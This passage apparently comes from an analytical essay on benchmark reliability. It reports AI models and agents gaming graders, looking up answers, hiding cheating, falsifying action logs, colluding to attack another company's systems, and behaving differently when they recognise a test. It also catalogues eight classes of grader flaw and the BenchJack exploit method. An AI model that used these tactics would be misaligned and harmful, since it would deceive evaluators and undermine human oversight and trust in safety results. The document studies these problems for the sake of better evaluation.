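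The closest analysis covered 34 contests scored by accuracy. In almost all of them, public and private scores rose together. Of the three clear exceptions, one did not divide its test items randomly, one had only 90 public items, and one had about 4,000 items from just seven people.

Roelofs and colleagues found signs of slight overfitting. In many contests, the gaps between public and private scores were larger than chance would predict, especially among the top 10% of submissions. But the gaps were usually under one percentage point. A gap that small hardly affects a rough estimate of a model's quality, though it could determine which of two close competitors ranks first.

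Ordinary use of a test can inflate scores far less than an attack would. In one contest with 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public items, public scores overstated private ones by about one point among the top submissions. If one person had used all those submissions for the random-guessing attack on a yes-or-no test of the same size, the score would have risen by about 14 points. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that serious overfitting is unlikely to arise naturally in normal work, but that conclusion doesn't cover a developer who deliberately tries to raise the score.

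### Why rankings survived, and whether they still do

Blum and Hardt offered one explanation in 2015. Researchers who use a test only to check whether a new model clearly beats their previous best behave much as the Ladder would make them behave. They discard most of the information in the scores, so they have less opportunity to overfit. Roelofs and colleagues add that making real progress in these contests was easier than overfitting substantially.

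In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that the main scientific product of benchmarks is rankings, not accuracy figures. Rankings on CIFAR-10 largely matched those on ImageNet, and the ImageNet rankings carried over to many other datasets. Hardt thinks the field was lucky, because nobody had worked out in advance why rankings should carry over.

Besides the unknown training data of language models, he gives two reasons why that luck may not last. Benchmarks now combine many tasks, which can make rankings sensitive to irrelevant changes, such as adding weak models. As models overtake the people who judge them, evaluators also use other models as graders, and these tend to score themselves too highly. Researchers can correct for that bias with some human judgements, but when the tested model is at least as good as the grader, even the best correction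 helps no more than doubling the number of human judgements would.

Blum and Hardt's explanation also covers only what developers learn from scores, not what they learn from reading a public benchmark's items. The old evidence applies better to a private test that occasionally returns an overall score, as long as the items have not leaked.

Even a perfectly secret test can reward narrow training. The new ImageNet images tested the same task as the old ones, so they could not have revealed a model that was good at ImageNet and bad at everything else. Agreement between results on different image datasets is better evidence of whether a model is that narrow, and the weak agreement Zhang found between benchmarks suggests that language models do less well by that standard.

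Chen and colleagues' disguised version of SWE-bench Verified is a rough modern equivalent of the new ImageNet test. DeepSeek-v4-Flash stayed well ahead of two OpenAI models on it, but GPT-5.4-mini went from 2.2 points ahead of GPT 5.1 to 0.6 points behind. Chance could explain that swap, and a few neighbouring models also changed places on ImageNet. Three models are too few to show whether rankings are still as stable as they were on ImageNet.

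## How models cheat the grader

A model can raise its own score during a test by tampering with the checks or looking up the answers. Its developer may neither want this nor know about it, whereas developers choose to train on leaked items or enter dozens of variants on a leaderboard.

### Why training can produce cheating

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely, whether the model did the task honestly or fooled the grader.

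Suppose a model can honestly repair 5% of a set of very hard bugs, but in 1% of its attempts it tampers with the checks instead, which always works. In a simplified form of training, the next version of the model uses each approach as often as it appeared among the successful attempts. Cheating then rises from 1% of attempts to 17% after one round, 80% after two and 99% after three. If the model could honestly repair 90%, cheating would reach only 1.4% after three rounds. Hard tasks therefore encourage cheating much more than easy ones, and on an impossible task only cheating earns a reward.

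OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes similar behaviour in the company's own training. An agent that had to recreate a software package found a weakness in the testing interface, copied the original package into its answer and received a high reward. In one training run, agents searched more and more often for hidden files and evaluation code, and training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation.

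Agents have more ways to cheat than models that only answer questions. NIST notes that a model that can write and run code can find many unintended ways to complete a task. NIST distinguishes two kinds of cheating. In "solution contamination", the model gets the answer during the test, for example by finding it online. In "grader gaming", it exploits a gap in the scoring system.

### Eight kinds of flaw

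*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews past cases of cheating and sorts the weaknesses behind them into eight classes.

| Flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The model and the grader share a computer, so the model can change things the grader relies on |
| Answers within reach | The model can find the reference solution in the test environment or download it |
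| Running the model's code | The grader runs or interprets material that the model wrote |
| Misleading an AI grader | Text in the answer can steer a language model towards a higher mark |
| Weak matching | The grader looks for certain words and accepts an answer that contains them |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The grader checks for something easier than the task |
| Unverified reports | The grader accepts test results or other signals that the model could have altered |
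| Excessive permissions | The model has more access than it needs, such as full control of the test computer |

Some of these flaws are harmless on their own. Internet access, for example, helps a model cheat only if there is something useful online, such as published solutions to the tasks.

### BenchJack

Wang and colleagues also built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to attack benchmarks. The agent first finds where the grader uses anything a model can influence. It then looks for the eight kinds of flaw, writes an exploit, and refines the exploit to get the highest score it can without doing the tasks. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official program with an ordinary agent, and it may use only the information and actions available to a model during the test.

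BenchJack attacked ten agent benchmarks with more than 8,600 tasks between them, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. It found 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, which combines several very different kinds of task, but BenchJack could still pass every task in one part of it.

The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor measure of how easy it is to cheat. Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, so one serious flaw could matter more than dozens of small ones. Poor isolation and unverified reports did the most damage, and each contributed to the main exploit on four benchmarks.

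These results show that a benchmark can lose its value without any of the warning signs of saturation. The best honest score might be 40%, with years of progress still to measure, when a new model finds a flaw that lets it pass every task. The results do not mean that published scores on the nine benchmarks are false, because BenchJack was instructed to cheat and could study each benchmark's code in advance, while a model under test normally starts with only the task.

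Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair the flaws. One round of repairs stopped almost all the original exploits. But when BenchJack attacked the repaired benchmarks, it found new exploits, and only four of the repairs cut the share of tasks it could cheat on by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable.

The researchers continued with the four benchmarks where repairs had worked best: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Within three rounds of attack and repair, the share of tasks BenchJack could cheat on fell from nearly all to under 10%. It fell to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

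Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to benchmark design. If a model and its grader run in the same process, for example, a small repair cannot separate them, and the makers have to rebuild the benchmark. This explanation is plausible but partly circular, because the researchers classed benchmarks as well designed partly on the grounds that the first repairs had held. The main exploit on SWE-bench Pro also relied on poor isolation, yet the benchmark's makers could apparently fix that without rebuilding it.

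A result of zero also means only that this attacker failed. Claude Code powered both the attacks and the repairs, so it may have missed the same weaknesses in both roles. A more capable model could find weaknesses that Claude Code missed.

### How often models cheat unprompted

How often models cheat without being told to depends heavily on the task. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 tests by METR, a research organisation that evaluates leading AI models. Models cheated in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks but in over 30% on research engineering tasks. The paper also cites chess experiments by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 hacked the game environment in 88% of runs when it was losing to a stronger opponent. Two older chat models did this only when the researchers nudged them.

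Kouremetis and colleagues ran their own study on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 cybersecurity puzzles. In each puzzle, the model must exploit a weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, known as a flag. The researchers gave 22 models from seven companies the 23 puzzles of medium difficulty. Every model had web search tools and attempted each puzzle once under each of three prompts:

- The baseline prompt did not mention cheating.
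- The standard prompt told the model to solve the puzzle legitimately, without searching for the solution or reading the flag from the test's own files.
- The severe prompt warned that the test was monitored, listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked the recording of every attempt for cheating, and a simpler program searched for suspicious commands and web queries. Where their results differed, Claude checked the recording again, and a person settled the remaining cases. The researchers excluded one model's results under the standard prompt because it made no valid attempts.

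| | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with any cheating | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Puzzles passed | 210 | 204 | 185 |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 (37.1%) | 30 (14.7%) | 11 (5.9%) |
| Average success, all passes | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Average success, honest passes only | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

At baseline, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The exception, DeepSeek-R1-0528, passed no puzzles. Removing the passes that involved cheating lowers average success from 41.5% to 26.1%. GPT-5.4 drops from ten passes to two, a difference that Kouremetis and colleagues describe as fivefold inflation.

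But the lower figure understates what the models could do. A model that looks up an answer might have solved the puzzle anyway, and with the standard prompt many did. GPT-5.4 went from two honest passes at baseline to nine. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles at baseline, only eight of them honestly, but passed 20 honestly with the standard prompt. Its baseline score was therefore quite a good estimate of how many puzzles it could solve, even though 11 of those passes were dishonest.

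The same is true of the whole group, to a lesser extent. The 21 models with valid results under both prompts averaged 42.4% success at baseline with cheating counted and 26.9% with it excluded. Under the standard prompt, they solved 36.0% honestly. If the researchers caught all the cheating, the baseline score overstated honest ability by about six points rather than 15.

It is also debatable whether all of the baseline behaviour counts as cheating. The models had search tools and no rule against using them to find solutions, and 161 of the 167 attempts that the researchers flagged involved web searches.

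The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on similar puzzles, and all five tried to get around the rules even though the rules were clear, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. CyberScoop adds that the models did not reliably admit this when asked and often did not mention it in their written reasoning, so evaluators cannot depend on a model to report its own cheating.

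### What stern instructions can do

In the Cybench study, the severe prompt cut the number of passes that involved cheating from 78 to 11, and fourteen models no longer had any. Attempts to search the web for solutions fell from 161 to 25, but attempts to find the flag in the test environment rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that had never tried this at baseline did so under the severe prompt. In seven cases, a model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

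Kouremetis and colleagues conclude that severe prompts have no measurable downside. The averages support this, but Claude Opus 4.8's honest passes fell from 20 under the standard prompt to 14 under the severe one. The researchers estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four puzzles by chance, so a fall of six may be a real effect of the severe prompt. With 22 models, though, one or two large differences are likely to occur by chance.

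Other studies suggest that a prompt's wording affects how often models cheat. Kouremetis and colleagues cite *ImpossibleBench*, which uses coding tasks that a model can pass only by breaking the specification. Stricter instructions reduced cheating on these tasks from over 85% to as little as 1%. The same prompt may be much less effective on another model, so evaluators still need to check the recordings.

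Everyone who wrote the Cybench study works at Dreadnode, which sells security services and so has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary cybersecurity tests are unreliable. The study used Dreadnode's own software, and one of the tested models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also the main judge. This model had the second-lowest rate of cheating, but Anthropic's models as a group had the highest rate at baseline, so there is no obvious sign that the judge favoured its own developer. The paper includes the prompts and the results for every model, so outsiders can repeat the test.

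### Why NIST found so few cases

On the same benchmark, NIST had found successful cheating in 0.3% of recordings, which it described as a lower bound. That figure isn't directly comparable to Dreadnode's 37.1%, because NIST divided the number of cheated solutions by all recordings, including those of failed attempts, while Dreadnode divided by successful attempts only. Dreadnode's 78 cases make up 15.4% of all its baseline attempts, about 50 times NIST's rate.

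The two groups also counted differently. NIST counted four cases, three with GPT-5 and one with o3, in which the model solved a puzzle using a solution it found online. Dreadnode counted every successful attempt in which the model tried to cheat, whether or not the cheating helped. Dreadnode's figure is therefore more likely to be too high, and NIST's is more likely to be too low.

The choice of models probably matters too. NIST tested older models. Only DeepSeek-R1-0528 appears in both studies, and neither found it cheating. Dreadnode also gave its models dedicated search tools, while NIST describes models using coding tools to reach the internet. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that some earlier evaluations may have had default instructions that discouraged cheating. Neither study changed these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

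A third study, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, is easier to compare with Dreadnode's because it also measured cheating as a share of successful attempts. It found cheating in 16 of 464, or 3.4%, according to Kouremetis and colleagues. The rate of cheating on Cybench therefore depends on the set-up, and a single figure would not mean much.

Anthropic described Cybench as saturated after Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly all of it, but Kouremetis and colleagues found no sign in the company's report that it had checked those results for cheating. In their own tests, the same model solved 12 to 17 of the 23 puzzles without cheating, depending on the prompt. They gave each model only one attempt per puzzle and at most 30 minutes, so these scores do not disprove Anthropic's, but they suggest that evaluators should examine how a model passed before retiring a benchmark as too easy.

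### One model with three time horizons

Cheating can also make it impossible to measure a model's ability, even if the evaluators detect it. METR (2026) had this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its usual harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden checks. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but the model's result changed greatly when METR counted them differently.

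| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the first estimate puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The last estimate would be equivalent to nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

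The estimates differ so much partly because METR's longest tasks take a person only about a day. To get a time horizon of 270 hours, METR has to extend the trend in the model's results far beyond the tasks the model attempted. Suppose the odds of success halve whenever tasks become twice as long. If the model passes 50% of 11.3-hour tasks, its time horizon is 11.3 hours. If counting cheating as success raises the pass rate on those tasks to 96%, the time horizon becomes about 270 hours.

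None of the three methods gives a fair estimate of honest ability. Counting cheating as failure gives the model no credit for tasks it could have solved properly, as happened with Claude Opus 4.8 on Cybench. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model did not do. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

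METR considered none of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It still had to judge whether the model was dangerous, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but an independent test could no longer support it alone, and some of the replacement evidence came from the developer. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

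### Agents that tried to learn how they were scored

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 difficult cybersecurity tasks. Each task requires an agent to retrieve a flag by exploiting a specified weakness in a program. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages. Around 700 of those later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

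The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They examined about 1,300 recordings, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever correctly solved 198 of the tasks, or 22% of the benchmark. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. This fits the training example above, in which cheating spreads fastest when honest work rarely succeeds.

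Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could have submitted the correct flag for any task and received full marks. But some of them had read the paper that describes the benchmark and concluded that a second check would examine how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the days the agents spent trying to deceive it did not improve their scores.

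Much of this effort went into learning how the grader worked. An agent normally stops running when it submits its answer, so it cannot observe the grading that follows. Some agents left behind small programs to report on the grader after the agents had finished. One of these programs eventually reported the beginning of the command that started the grader. Other agents ended their runs early or risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest of the agents.

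The same search led agents to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the grader judged an answer. In a short summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the grader worked. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or passwords and computers they could share.

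OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking up solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. The two accounts are compatible. The agents began by looking for ways to pass their tasks, and many continued after they had the flags because they thought the flags were not enough. Wijk and colleagues' explanation fits this later stage better, since agents that were only looking for answers would have stopped once they had them.

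The agents also tried to alter the recordings of their own actions. At least 96 of the recordings that Wijk and colleagues examined, about 7%, contained false command output. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed one word, but the recording showed another. All the cases the researchers found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Both Dreadnode and METR rely on recordings to detect cheating, so a model that could alter them convincingly would make those checks much less reliable.

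The agents knew the rule they were trying to get around, because their instructions said that an answer would fail unless they used the specified weakness. A similar warning reduced cheating in the Cybench study, but here the warning also gave agents a reason to make their cheating look legitimate. An evaluator who sees less cheating after a stern warning should therefore consider whether the model has become better at hiding it.

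It is unclear how often other models would behave like this. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also removed some of its usual protections for the test. When it later added the instructions and harness from ChatGPT, the tendency to attack the test infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases.

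The independent investigation had limits too. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove confidential information from the report. Wijk and colleagues could not question the internal model, and they had only six days at OpenAI's offices to study a huge amount of material. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They caught several mistakes in its work and expect they missed others.

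## How models recognise that they are being tested

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had read about the benchmark they were working on and tried to satisfy a second check that did not exist. Most tests are less obvious, but newer models often recognise them anyway. This matters most for safety tests, whose makers want to know how a model behaves when nobody is testing it.

Evaluation awareness covers three things that researchers measure separately: whether a model can tell a test from real use, whether it says so in its written reasoning, and whether it behaves differently as a result. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and a model that does mention it may not change its behaviour.

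### How well models can tell the difference

In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the scores for tests and for real conversations follow normal curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.83 can sort about 75% of each group correctly with a suitable cut-off. On transcripts of agents at work, the best AUC was 0.95, which would mean about 88% under the same assumption.

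*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models and newer transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The researchers asked each model questions about every transcript, such as whether the answer would go to a user or an evaluator, and used the share of "test" verdicts as the score. Questions that worked well on one model could fail on another, so they chose up to five of 20 questions for each model.

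The AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.76 this time, so the result depends on the transcripts as well as the model.

Some of this skill may come from cues that have little to do with testing. The test transcripts were mostly short questions and answers, while the real ones included many coding sessions, so a model could classify many transcripts correctly by recognising the type of task. Li and colleagues also found that every model rated conversations with Claude as more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini models. The identity of the model in the transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores for real conversations, when it should have explained none.

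Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit, because a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. This assumes that the models answered honestly. In *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Constantin (2026) reports that Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when they are being evaluated.

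### What models say in their reasoning

Evaluators can also search a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in one set of tests. The rate rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic's system card (the safety report it published with the model). The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% in a training run that Apollo Research and OpenAI studied.

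Developers do not have to teach models to recognise tests. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied reasoning about grading and oversight, which they call metagaming. In OpenAI's o3, this reasoning emerged from training meant only to improve the model's abilities. A model rewarded by graders has, in effect, an incentive to work out what they reward.

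*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that stated awareness gives only a minimum estimate of how often a model recognises a test, because the model may not say so and developers often show outsiders only part of its reasoning. A fall in stated awareness is therefore hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than its predecessor, but its system card, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, adds that the model can often distinguish tests from real use without saying so.

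In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared models' outputs with their internal activity. They gave six open-weight models pairs of prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and recorded the average difference in internal activity between the two. They then used that difference to distinguish ordinary user prompts from benchmark questions, which worked moderately well, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model.

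However, a language model acting as judge found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to questions from an honesty benchmark. Across individual prompts, the correlation between the internal signal and the judge's score stayed below 0.19, little higher than Heidari and colleagues got from random directions in the models' activity. Because the judge found so few signs of awareness, even a good internal signal was unlikely to correlate strongly with the score. The result is still a reason not to substitute one measure for the other.

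### When recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises a capability test can use that knowledge to cheat. Anthropic investigated one such case in March 2026, after running Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online. In some runs, the model concluded that its question came from a test, identified the benchmark and obtained the answer. Anthropic then blocked the leaked answers and reran 11 affected problems. The model still solved eight, so the leaks had added about three correct answers to its score.

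A model that recognises a safety test can look safer than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Claude models in a situation designed to tempt them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same statement made little difference (57% and 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment. Because the prompt told Fable 5.2 about the test, the experiment also does not measure how often the model would notice by itself.

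Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings on a test and in similar situations during real coding work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% in real use. Yet all six did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

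A likely reason is that many models misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they inferred that it measured respect for warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. The test cases and the real ones matched only approximately, so some of the gap may have other causes.

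Other studies have found that a model's belief that it is being observed has little effect on its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two of them. Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether 25 models from 2025 or earlier complied with requests more or less often when they believed they were being observed. Only five models showed a difference of more than one percentage point. Knecht and colleagues found that stated awareness had limited influence on behaviour.

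Experiments that alter a model's internal activity give better evidence about cause. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to mention tests, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a similar result for a later Claude model. Suppressing one internal signal of test awareness moderately increased misbehaviour, while suppressing other signals, or random ones, had much smaller effects. So at least some models behave well in tests partly because they believe they are being tested.

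The latest system cards report more evaluation awareness but say little about its effects. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools to read the model's internal activity and had a judge score each transcript from its behavioural audits. In 43% of transcripts, the judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card does not estimate how much safer or less safe those choices made the model look. Without that estimate, readers cannot correct the card's other results for evaluation awareness.

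According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of test awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. thezvi guesses that the model recognised some of the biology tests and held back, since its scores barely improved on its predecessor's. One outside evaluator found large improvements in biology and another found both gains and losses, but differences between the tests could also explain these varying results.

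### What a pass is worth

A simple calculation shows how much recognition can cost. Suppose one model in ten is unsafe, safe models always pass, and the test catches 90% of the unsafe models that do not recognise it. Unsafe models that do recognise it behave well and pass. If a is the share of unsafe models that recognise the test, the share of unsafe models that pass is:

f = a + 0.1 × (1 − a)

The probability that a model is unsafe, given that it passed, is then:

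P(unsafe | pass) = 0.1f / (0.1f + 0.9)

With 1,000 models, of which 100 are unsafe, this gives:

| Unsafe models that recognise the test | Unsafe models that pass | Chance that a model that passed is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1.1% |
| A tenth | 19 | 2.1% |
| Half | 55 | 5.8% |
| Four fifths | 82 | 8.4% |
| All | 100 | 10% |

Before the test, the probability that the model was unsafe was 10%. A pass lowers it to about 2% if a tenth of unsafe models recognise the test, but only to about 8% if four fifths do, in which case the evaluator learns almost nothing from the result. A more sensitive test would not help much, because even one that caught every unsafe model that failed to recognise it would lower the probability only to 8.2%.

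The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that models behave well once they recognise a test. If four fifths recognise it but only a quarter of those change their behaviour, a pass lowers the probability to 3%. A high rate of stated awareness is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a good result, which is why cheema's complaint about the missing estimate matters. Hsu and Arnesen's result concerns the opposite error, since safe models can fail a test they misread.

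Some evaluators have decided that they cannot reach a verdict when a model is aware of being tested. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside group that declined to formally assess an Anthropic model because the model mentioned being evaluated so often. METR had a similar problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated.

### How publication makes tests recognisable

Evaluators publish their methods so that others can check them. A paper on a new safety test describes the test scenarios and often includes examples. Journalists and bloggers discuss the results, developers summarise them in system cards, and forum users argue about the model's reasoning. Developers then train the next generation of models on much of this text, and those models can learn what safety tests look like and what evaluators hope to see.

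*The Argument*, an essay on the limits of AI evaluation, calls this the "cost ratchet", because each generation of models learns how people tested the one before. Unlike contamination, this does not require a model to have seen any of the test's items. The model may recognise a new scenario because it resembles a type it has read about. A private test set therefore protects less against this than against memorised answers, especially if its makers publicly describe what kind of test it is. *The Argument* considers secrecy a temporary solution at best, because a capable model could infer the methods from indirect evidence. It adds that secrecy conflicts with the norms of science and regulation.

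*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models may have behaved more safely because they had learned about evaluations in training, even when they never mentioned a test. If so, searching the models' reasoning would not reveal the effect.

It is much less clear how much of the rise in awareness comes from published tests. Heidari and colleagues found the internal signal in the two Olmo models before any assistant training, using checkpoints that the developers had released from several stages of training. The signal became stronger when developers trained the models on example answers. At the earliest of these stages, the model had learned only from a large collection of text. This fits the idea of a loop, but the model could also have learned in general that exam questions differ from conversation. The rise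 during o3's capability training can be explained without any new texts about tests. To separate these causes, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one without any writing about evaluations, and compare them on tests that neither had encountered.

### Does penalising deception hide it?

*The Argument* describes a second way that safety work could undermine evaluation. If developers penalise the deception they detect, a model can avoid the penalty by becoming honest or by deceiving in ways they don't detect. The detector gives the same result in both cases. As with cheating, training can produce undetected deception without the model planning it.

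In the example above, when four fifths of the 100 unsafe models recognise the test, it catches 18 of the other 20. The share of unsafe models that behave well only under test then rises from 80% to 98% (80 of 82). Screening therefore leaves a group of unsafe models that are harder to find, but it also reduces their number from 100 to 82, so on this arithmetic alone the test is still worth running.

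Training is less predictable than screening because it changes a model instead of rejecting it, and could turn an openly deceptive model into a secretly deceptive one. *The Argument* reports that this happened when OpenAI penalised deceptive reasoning in o3. The model kept behaving deceptively but stopped showing signs of it in its reasoning. This is good evidence against penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, but weaker evidence against penalising what it does, since those penalties at least target the behaviour itself.

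OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models to read and reason about a set of rules against deception before acting, as described in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). After this training, the rate of "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task, fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But OpenAI warned that the models might also have become better at recognising tests, in which case the fall would overstate the improvement in real use.

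Fable 5.2 provides a more recent but weaker hint. peralice found almost no cheating in most of the environments built to tempt it. However, it still cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, and it generally seemed about as prone as Claude Opus 5.5 to overclaim and exploit weak graders. This would fit with training having removed cheating mainly from situations that look like traps, but cheating in traps may also be easier to train away.

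The best evidence against the argument comes from behaviour outside tests. In July 2026, OpenAI described how it had paused internal use of a model after several incidents and built new tests from them. Improving the model's results on those tests also made it behave more safely in production. A model that had learned only to hide its behaviour during tests should not have improved in production. However, OpenAI judges production behaviour with its own monitoring, which could also miss well-hidden deception.

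More reasoning about graders does not necessarily mean more deception. The researchers who studied metagaming found no instances of the model taking on a misaligned persona, and successful reward hacking remained very rare over the period they examined. In a passage quoted in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, they write that metagaming "does not in itself cause harm", though a model would need it to get around monitoring. *The Argument* lists the effect of anti-deception training as an open question. That effect probably depends on how much easier it is for a particular model to learn concealment than honesty, which no one has measured.

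### Realistic tests and measurements inside the model

One response is to make tests more realistic, but this is harder for complex tasks. To test an agent that manages a company's purchasing, an evaluator has to invent consistent prices, contracts, emails and software, while the model needs to find only one inconsistency. *The Argument* conjectures that the model's advantage is fundamental, but accepts that an easy way to generate consistent environments would prove the conjecture wrong. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns, according to Infobae, that a setting one generation of models finds realistic may look artificial to the next.

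Evaluators can invent less of a test by having the new model continue real, anonymised conversations with an earlier model. OpenAI researchers tried this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and found that models judged that they were being tested about as often as they did in production, unlike in traditional evaluations. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the new rate better than the previous model's rate did in eight of 11 cases. It also predicted better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts in all four cases where the researchers could compare them. These results are encouraging, but if the simulation and the previous model's rate were equally likely to give the better prediction, the simulation would still win at least eight of 11 cases about 11% of the time.

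Basing tests on real conversations does not remove every clue that they are tests. Infobae notes that a model may still recognise a simulation if the replies from its tools are inconsistent. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages in real conversations with new ones, and the original model's style still affected whether other models took the conversations for tests. Ordinary usage also contains few examples of the most serious misbehaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, a simulation of 100,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. Evaluators still need artificial scenarios for such cases, and models recognise these scenarios most easily.

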